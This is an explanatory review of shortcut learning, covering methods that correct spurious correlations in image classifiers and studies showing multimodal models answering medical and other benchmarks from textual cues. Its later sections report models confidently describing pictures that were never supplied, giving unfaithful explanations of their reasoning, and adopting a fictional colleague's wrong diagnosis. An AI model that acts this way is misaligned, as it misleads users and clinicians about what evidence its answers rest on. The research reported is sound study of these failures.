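Group DRO fails on its own when the network is large, because a network that has memorised the exceptions has almost no loss left to correct in any group. Sagawa and colleagues solved this by limiting how closely the network could fit the data, either with an unusually strong penalty on large weights or by stopping training early. With these limits, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task, while average accuracy stayed high.

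They also tried adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant and n_g is the number of training examples in the group, because small groups usually do worse on new data than in training. On Waterbirds, the added term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced a much cheaper method, also called deep feature reweighting. It assumes that a network with a shortcut has usually learned the core feature as well, but that its last layer gives too much weight to the spurious one. The method has three steps:

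1. Train the network in the standard way.
2. Assemble a small set with equal numbers from every group, preferably from examples that the network has not seen.
3. Retrain only the last layer on this set.

People need to label the groups only for the small set. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* reports that a set a quarter the size of the training data gave results similar to those of Group DRO in the original experiments. But the smallest group limits the size of the set. With only the Waterbirds training pictures, someone could use 56 from each group, or 224 out of 4,795.

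### When a group is empty

Suppose that every waterbird in the training data is on water and every landbird is on land. Group DRO then has only two groups to compare, and a rule based on the background classifies both perfectly. Giving more weight to the missing groups changes nothing, because they contain no examples. Last-layer retraining fails too, because a set with equal numbers from each group would be empty.

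Labels alone cannot solve this problem, because the bird and the background predict them equally well. People have to add other information, such as marks on irrelevant regions or pictures that break the correlation. Marks provided this information on Decoy MNIST, where the shade matched the label in every training image. Pictures that break the correlation can provide it even if nobody has labelled the birds in them.

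### Penalising a direction inside the network

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used such pictures to locate the background inside a network. The researchers, at the interpretability company Goodfire, built a version of Waterbirds with 2,066 training birds in which the background always matched the bird. They started from DINOv2, a network already trained on a broad collection of pictures. It represents each picture as a list of 384 numbers, z, from which a classifier computes a score s(z) for the label. Their method works as follows:

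1. Take 64 birds and show each on both a water background and a land background.
2. Average the difference in z between the two versions, and scale it to a length of 1. The result, v, is the direction in which z moves when the background changes.
3. Train the network on the birds, adding a penalty for reliance on v.

The total loss is

classification loss + λ · average of ν(z, v)²,

where ν measures how much the score responds to a change along v. The simplest choice is the gradient in that direction, ν = ∇s(z) · v. For a linear score s(z) = w · z + b, this is w · v, which is zero exactly when moving z along v leaves the score unchanged. Another choice replaces a picture's position along v with that of a different picture and records the change in the score.

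For the test, the researchers showed the network each of 256 new birds on both backgrounds. Standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. Training with the penalty on the network's final representation reached between 93% and 97.7%, depending on ν. Because the test used the same birds on both backgrounds, the improvement is good evidence that the network relied less on the background.

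When the researchers kept DINOv2 fixed and trained only the classifier, the choice of direction mattered more than the choice of ν. Worst-group accuracy averaged about 90% with the average difference, compared with about 80% with a direction found by training a classifier to detect the background. The direction that best detects the background can differ from the one along which the background changes z most. Suppose that going from land to water raises one number in z by 2 and another by 1. If other factors give the first a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25, the best linear detector weights them in proportion to 2/4 and 1/0.25, or 1 to 8. Penalising that direction mainly restricts use of the second number, so the classifier can still use the first, where the background has the larger effect.

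Accuracy also fell as the researchers rotated the penalised direction away from the average difference. The rotation serves a similar purpose to the random marks of Shrestha and colleagues, and here the content of the annotation made a difference.

If training updates the whole network, the network may start to represent the background along a new direction that the penalty does not cover. The researchers therefore recalculated v from the paired pictures every 100 steps. In one experiment, recalculating it every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to about 95%. With much longer intervals, the network's reliance on the background grew back between recalculations.

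The method trains a model to follow whatever rule people specify, even a bad one. In a separate experiment on ImageNet pictures, the researchers trained one church classifier to rely on the church and another to rely on nearby trees. Covering the trees lowered the second classifier's score for "church" by about 71%.

### Letting a language model name the shortcut

Paired pictures are harder to make for chest X-rays than for birds, which people can paste onto new backgrounds. Networks had recognised a collapsed lung by the chest drain used to treat it, and the same patient can't easily be X-rayed with and without a drain. Fel, Kowal and colleagues tested whether a language model could find this shortcut. Their training set contained 576 chest X-rays with both a collapsed lung and a drain, and 576 with neither.

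They used a sparse autoencoder, which translates a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. From 12,288 features, they kept the 120 that best separated the two diagnoses. For each feature, they showed Claude Opus 5.5 the five X-rays that activated it most, with the relevant area highlighted, and asked for a rating from 0 to 10 of how likely the feature was to be a spurious cue. One version of the instructions mentioned drains, while the other asked only for cues that are not themselves evidence of a collapsed lung.

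With the general instructions, the model gave 38 features a score of at least 8, including drains, heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders. The researchers used these features to sort other X-rays into sets with many or few spurious cues, separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung. The differences between the two sets gave the directions to penalise. Several directions worked better than one, perhaps because drains vary in position or because there was more than one spurious cue.

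Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with standard training and 56.0% with training on data in which drains and collapsed lungs were unrelated. Some versions of the penalty that used directions from the language model matched or exceeded 56.0%.

The procedure still depended on people's labels for drains. The researchers used the language model's features to sort X-rays from a set of 600 that they had balanced by diagnosis and drain, and they chose the settings using a labelled validation set. The test set had only 25 patients per group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. Even the best results would be far too low for clinical use.

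### Five methods with very little data

Most tests of these methods use hundreds of exceptions to the spurious correlation, or more. The *Reproducibility study* compared five methods on 800 training pictures and 200 validation pictures, with only eight training examples in each rare group. It ran eight tests, using two patterns of spurious correlation for each of four datasets (coloured squares, smiling faces with a watermark, blond hair with gender as the spurious feature, and tissue samples from two hospitals). A ninth test used a somewhat larger set of ovarian follicles.

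Two of the methods are Group DRO and last-layer retraining. Two others, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, find a direction for the spurious feature inside the network, much as Fel, Kowal and colleagues did. P-ClArC removes differences along that direction, and RR-ClArC penalises the gradient along it. The fifth, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), edits pictures until the classifier's prediction changes. A teacher then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the edited picture to the training data with its original label.

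The table gives averages over the nine tests, calculated from the study's results with correct group labels.

| Method | What people supply | Average accuracy across groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Nothing beyond the label | 65% | 22% |
| Last-layer retraining | Group labels for a small set | 69% | 36% |
| Group DRO | Group labels for all pictures | 71% | 48% |
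| P-ClArC | Labels for the spurious feature | 75% | 48% |
| RR-ClArC | Labels for the spurious feature | 79% | 61% |
| CFKD | Judgements of edited pictures | 84% | 63% |

CFKD ranked first, but it had an advantage that a hospital would lack. Its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert. A real expert would have had to judge 4,000 edits, four for each of 1,000 pictures. One of the study's two authors, Sidney Bender, also helped to develop CFKD. On one version of the tissue samples, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while the two ClArC methods improved it in all nine tests.

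The setup put last-layer retraining at a disadvantage. To give all methods the same data, the study retrained the last layer on pictures the network had already seen and, in most cases, classified perfectly, which left almost no error to learn from. On the follicles, where the smallest group had 93 training pictures, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%, the best result of the five. Group DRO was also at a disadvantage because the study applied it to a network that had already learned the shortcut, instead of using it from the start.

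The study then replaced the correct group labels with labels inferred by SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps. SpRAy gave usable labels in only five of the nine tests, and in those a person usually had to pick out the clusters by eye. It failed completely when the spurious feature was gender. For the watermark, only 20% of the pictures it assigned to one rare group belonged there. Across the five usable tests, average worst-group accuracy fell by 2 to 11 points for the four methods that need group labels.

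Even with correct labels, it was hard to choose between versions of a corrected network. In most tests, the validation data contained only two pictures from each rare group, so a network's accuracy on that group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Even on the larger follicle set, a version of P-ClArC with higher validation accuracy averaged 76.6% across the test groups, while one with lower validation accuracy averaged 81.1%.

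## Do large language and multimodal models still take shortcuts?

Large language and multimodal models still take shortcuts, but the sources of these shortcuts are harder to trace. The classifiers in the earlier sections mostly learned their task from one labelled dataset, which researchers could search for spurious correlations. Large language models first learn from text gathered across the web, and multimodal models also learn from pictures. People then prompt the model, often without further training. A misleading cue can come from at least three places.

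- The benchmark's wording. A question or its answer options may give away the answer without the picture, much as SNLI's hypotheses gave away their labels.
- Pretraining. A model may have learned that fire hydrants stand in streets. It may also have seen the benchmark's own questions and answers, since many are public.
- The prompt. Worked examples or a user's suggestion can change which cue the model uses.

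Chi, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *CHIMERA*, tried to separate the sources of shortcuts in 15 open models, including versions of Qwen2.5-VL, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. They took diagrams from Wikipedia, which the models had probably seen in pretraining, and redrew the content of each as a plain graph. The models identified items slightly more accurately in the original diagrams than in the graphs (80.6% against 76.1%), a difference the researchers attribute to memorised pictures. The wording of the questions had the largest effect. Some models identified items about as well without any diagram, although the researchers had tried to filter out questions that didn't need one.

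A model that can answer without a picture may still use the picture when it has one. Similarly, in natural language inference, BERT used the premise much of the time, even though many hypotheses were enough to predict the label. Showing that a benchmark can be passed without images therefore doesn't show that a model ignores the images it is given, which requires a separate test.

### Passing a benchmark without the images

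Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of Gemini (2.5-Pro and 3-Pro) on the questions from six benchmarks without the pictures or videos. They left the prompts unchanged, so the models had no warning that anything was missing. They then computed

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks near the top of that range.

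These scores include lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, which make up the VQA-RAD test of radiology images, tossing a coin gives a mirage score of at least 50%. If c is the accuracy of guessing, a fairer measure is

(accuracy without images − c) / (accuracy with images − c).

On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 44% correctly without images and 61.5% with them. Its mirage score, the share of its accuracy that it kept without images, is 71%, or 57% after correcting for guessing. Models differed. Without images, Gemini-3-Pro kept only 47% to 55% of its accuracy on the three benchmarks for which Asadi and colleagues give counts of right answers.

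They also trained a model to answer without images. They started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process images, and trained it using ReXVQA, a collection of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays.

1. They took 100,000 questions from the public training set and removed the X-rays.
2. They trained the model for three passes to give the right answer from the text alone. They used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small addition to them.
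3. They tested it on questions held back from training.

The text-only model beat every leading multimodal model in the comparison, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Unlike the model, the radiologists had not practised on 100,000 questions from the same source. The model is unlikely to have seen the benchmark's questions in pretraining, because it came out about nine months before the benchmark. Like the hypothesis-only tests, the experiment shows that the text contains strong cues, but it does not show that other models use them.

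### Why asking for a guess gives lower scores

Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need a picture by telling a model that the picture is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with silently leaving the picture out. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks they tested when it was asked to guess. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, scores were higher with silent removal in 23 subjects, lower in five and the same in two.

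They suggest that asking the model to guess makes it more cautious, so it reasons from the obvious content of the question. When it behaves as if a picture were there, it may also use patterns learned from similar benchmarks. In a related test, naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images, which fits this explanation. But they did not examine the model's internal workings, and the comparison covers only one model. A filter based on guessing will probably miss some questions that a model can answer from the text.

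### Filtering questions with B-Clean

B-Clean, the filter that Asadi and colleagues propose, uses silent removal instead:

1. Give every model in the comparison all the questions without their images.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. As an option, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any available training set, and remove the questions it can answer too.
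4. Test the models with images on the remaining questions.

They applied it to three models without the optional step. The arrows show accuracy with images before and after filtering.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
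| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro changed places on the first two benchmarks, so the unfiltered ranking depended partly on questions that models could answer without looking.

The filter removed about three quarters of the questions, but this does not mean that the text gave away three quarters of the answers. If three models guess independently among five options, the chance that at least one is right is

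1 − (4/5)³ = 49%.

B-Clean would therefore discard about half of a benchmark even if every question needed its picture. It keeps the questions whose wording misled all three models, so a model that still relies on the wording when given the picture can score below chance, as GPT-5.1 did on MicroVQA (15.4%, where guessing gives 20%). Asadi and colleagues caution that the filtered scores are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the filtering.

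### Questions that clinicians say need the picture

Clinicians can judge directly whether a question needs its picture. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on picture-based diagnostic questions from the medical journals *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Without the pictures, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the *JAMA* questions.

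The researchers then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the picture. Many were little more than "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 answered 66.3% correctly with the picture and still got 37.7% without it, compared with 20% for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 did about as well. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually declined to answer.

The wrong options provided part of the cue. When the researchers replaced all four with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the picture fell to 20%, the rate expected from guessing. With the picture, the same change made the task easier, and accuracy rose to 90.9%. The model may have remembered the original sets of options, or learned which diagnosis in such a set is usually right. Shuffling the options also lowered GPT-5's accuracy without the picture, from 37.7% to 32.0%, but the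 difference was only ten questions.

Gu and colleagues also had three board-certified clinicians rate the benchmarks from 1 to 3 on ten criteria, five for reasoning and five for visual difficulty. The criteria included whether someone could answer from the text alone and how closely they would have to look at the picture. The clinicians' agreement, measured by a version of kappa for several raters, ranged from 0.67 to 0.90. They rated the NEJM questions as demanding both to reason through and to interpret visually, and most of the *JAMA* questions as answerable from the text, which matches the effect of removing the pictures.

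The ratings were a poorer guide for VQA-RAD. Clinicians rated the dataset as dependent on its images, but Asadi and colleagues found that models kept much of their accuracy without them. People can judge what evidence a person would need to answer a question, but a model may find a cue in the wording that people have not noticed.

### Cues in the answer options

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcut cues in 7,706 questions from six medical benchmarks. Across 13 versions of open models, average accuracy was 62.6% with the full question, 54.0% without the picture, and 29.7% with only the answer options.

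To find out which cues the models used, the researchers edited the options while keeping the right answer the same. In 306 questions, the right option was noticeably longer or more specific than the rest. Rewriting the wrong options to match lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average. Removing words such as "always" and "never" from wrong options lowered it by 3.5 points, and it fell by 4.8 points when the researchers evened out details of place or direction that had appeared only in the right option.

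After the changes to length, models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the unedited wrong options 2.9 points less often. This shift towards the options that had gained the cue suggests that models relied on it, and that the drop wasn't just a result of the editing making the questions confusing. Some of the effect may not be a shortcut, because a longer and more specific wrong option may also be more convincing for legitimate reasons. Medical experts judged 142 of 150 sampled edits valid.

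The researchers also assembled MedQA-MM, a set of 1,000 filtered or repaired questions. Average accuracy was 5.2% without the picture and 26.6% with the full question. The below-chance accuracy without the picture probably results from selecting questions that models cannot answer from text, as with B-Clean. The low accuracy on full questions comes partly from problems with the questions or their data, not only from poor vision. These problems were the main cause of 29 of 70 sampled mistakes.

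### Do models ignore the pictures they have?

Researchers can test whether a model uses a picture by editing the picture. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this with POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in a picture. They took pictures that contained the object and either blacked out its pixels, blacked out the whole box around it, or had an image generator replace it with something unrelated. The table gives the share of "yes" answers, which should be zero after the replacement.

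| Model | Original | Object blacked out | Box blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |

The models did use the pictures, since their accuracy dropped to near chance without them. But they often reported an object that was no longer there, apparently because the rest of the scene suggested it. The replacement test is the strongest evidence, because blacking out only the object's pixels leaves its outline visible. Even in that test, some wrong answers may come from imperfect edits.

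The yes-or-no answers also hide changes in confidence. Lan and colleagues measured

Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no),

which is positive when the model favours "yes". Every edit lowered Δ, often without changing the answer. Accuracy alone therefore understates how much the models respond to the object itself.

For 40 NEJM questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the picture with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct, and left the text alone. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers take this as a sign of brittle associations between pictures and answers. However, a model that ignored the picture would give the same answer both times, so it could be right on the new version only where it had been wrong before. For GPT-5, that is at most 16.7% of the questions. Since it scored 51.7%, it often followed the new picture,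 though less reliably than the original. Its accuracy may have fallen because the new pictures were harder to read, or because it remembered some of the published questions.

### When the text contradicts the picture

A model can also use both picture and text but give the text too much weight. *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley, Diao and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 945 NEJM questions, using models that newer ones have since replaced. GPT-4V Turbo answered 63% of the questions correctly with picture and text, 48% with text alone and 37% with the picture alone. It was more accurate when the text was longer. People who answered the same questions on the journal's website averaged 49% and did no better with longer text.

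The researchers then added misleading text to the 348 questions that GPT-4V Turbo had answered correctly from the picture alone. When a fictional colleague suggested a wrong diagnosis, accuracy fell to 27%, and the model adopted the suggestion in 68% of cases. When the text gave an invented patient history that pointed to another disease, accuracy fell to 6.8%.

Some of this drop may be due to chance, because the researchers chose questions the model had already answered correctly, and its answers sometimes changed between runs. But chance cannot explain why it chose the suggested diagnosis so often. Whether following the text is a mistake depends on what the text contains. A patient's history is real evidence, and a doctor would also weigh it against an unclear picture. A colleague's unexplained opinion is much weaker evidence, particularly when it contradicts a finding the model could identify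 by itself. Buckley and colleagues note that doctors have also missed findings on a scan because they trusted a written report.

### Familiar surroundings

The cow on the beach has a close equivalent in multimodal models. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, found that Llama-3.2-11B recognised fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% of the time in unusual places such as a warehouse. Their method searches for such cues automatically:

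1. GPT-4 lists things that often appear alongside an object, and filters out those that are part of it.
2. An object detector ranks a large set of pictures by how clearly each cue is present.
3. The model under test says whether it sees the object in the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pictures.
4. The cue with the largest difference between the two counts as the strongest one for that object.

The researchers did this once with pictures that contained the object and once with pictures that didn't. The table shows average results on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

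| Model | Object recognised, cue present | Object recognised, cue absent | Object falsely reported, cue present | Object falsely reported, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |

Choosing the largest difference for each object exaggerates the averages somewhat, although a comparison with random rankings indicated that the differences were not just due to chance. Pictures without the cue may also be harder for other reasons, such as a smaller object. This objection applies less to false reports, because those pictures contain no object to recognise.

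Warning the models did not solve the problem. Without a warning, Qwen2-VL-7B recognised objects 98.1% of the time with the strongest cue and 91.9% without it. When Hosseini and colleagues told the model which cue was strongest, those figures fell to 97.0% and 88.9%. They found a similar gap in simple classifiers trained on the output of a model's image encoder, so the shortcut does not come only from the language part.

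### Wires and ink

The drains and ink that misled earlier medical classifiers have counterparts in multimodal models. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, searched for them without choosing a suspect in advance. Their method tests thousands of ordinary English words:

1. CLIP scores how well each picture matches each word.
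2. A linear model learns to predict a word's scores from the internal activity of the model under test. Its weights give a direction v for that word.
3. The method measures how much a small step along v changes S, the log-probability of an answer such as "malignant". The word's importance is the average of ∇S · v over the pictures.

This is the same derivative that Fel, Kowal and colleagues penalised in training to make a network ignore backgrounds.

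When the researchers prompted OpenFlamingo-4B, a small open model, to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones, "wiring" ranked among its top concepts. The X-rays that best matched this concept showed pacemaker wires and the leads of heart monitors. Like a chest drain, these are signs that doctors already thought the patient was ill. The ranking suggests what the model may use, and removing the wires from X-rays would test this directly.

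In Janizek and colleagues' study of skin pictures, the words "tattoo" and "purpura" ranked highly for malignancy in OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, but the matching pictures showed dermatologists' ink marks. The researchers added purple dots to generated pictures of skin with no spot on it. On dark skin, the dots made the model more likely to answer "malignant" whether or not the prompt included labelled examples. On light skin, they did so only when the prompt had no examples. The same model can therefore take a shortcut under one prompt and not under another, so an audit with a single prompt may miss it.

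In tests with planted features, the method failed to detect reliance on an object's position, though an attribution map would show such reliance well.

### Does written reasoning reveal the cue?

Many current models write out their reasoning before or after an answer. Attribution maps might be unnecessary if this reasoning identified the cue that mattered, and Wang and colleagues tested whether it does. They took 200 questions whose pictures contained an arrow, circle or similar mark that hinted at the answer, and made a second version of each with the mark erased. Each model answered both versions ten times. GPT-5.4 judged whether the written explanations for the original version used the mark. The researchers then calculated how often an explanation that used the mark went with an answer that was right with the mark and wrong without it.

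This happened in 14.3% of such cases for GPT-5.4-mini, whose overall accuracy fell by 3.6 points, and in 13.4% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, whose overall accuracy fell by 3.8 points. Other models often mentioned the marks but lost almost no accuracy, so mentioning a cue is weak evidence that the answer depended on it. The measure counts only explanations that used the mark, so it can't show when a model relies on a cue without mentioning it.

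Asadi and colleagues found evidence of that failure. When models answered benchmark questions without the pictures, they often reasoned from an imagined picture that would justify the answer, without mentioning the cues in the text. Their descriptions resembled those they gave for real pictures. On a separate set of 200 questions with no pictures, GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time on average. When asked what tissue a missing microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

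These explanations are plausible but cannot be faithful, since there was no picture to describe. Models usually have a picture, and their explanations may be more faithful when they do. But when Gu and colleagues read models' explanations by hand, they also found correct answers accompanied by invented visual findings.

### The newest models

Newer models do better on some of these tests. When shown the pictures, GPT-5 correctly answered 66.3% of the 175 picture-dependent NEJM questions, and GPT-4o answered 46.3%. But GPT-4o usually declined to answer when the picture was missing, which is safer in a clinic than a confident guess. Asadi and colleagues likewise found that the newest version of a model sometimes described missing pictures more often than earlier versions did.

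GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 are among the most recent models in these studies. There seem to be no published tests of this kind yet on Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so it is not known how far the results apply to them.
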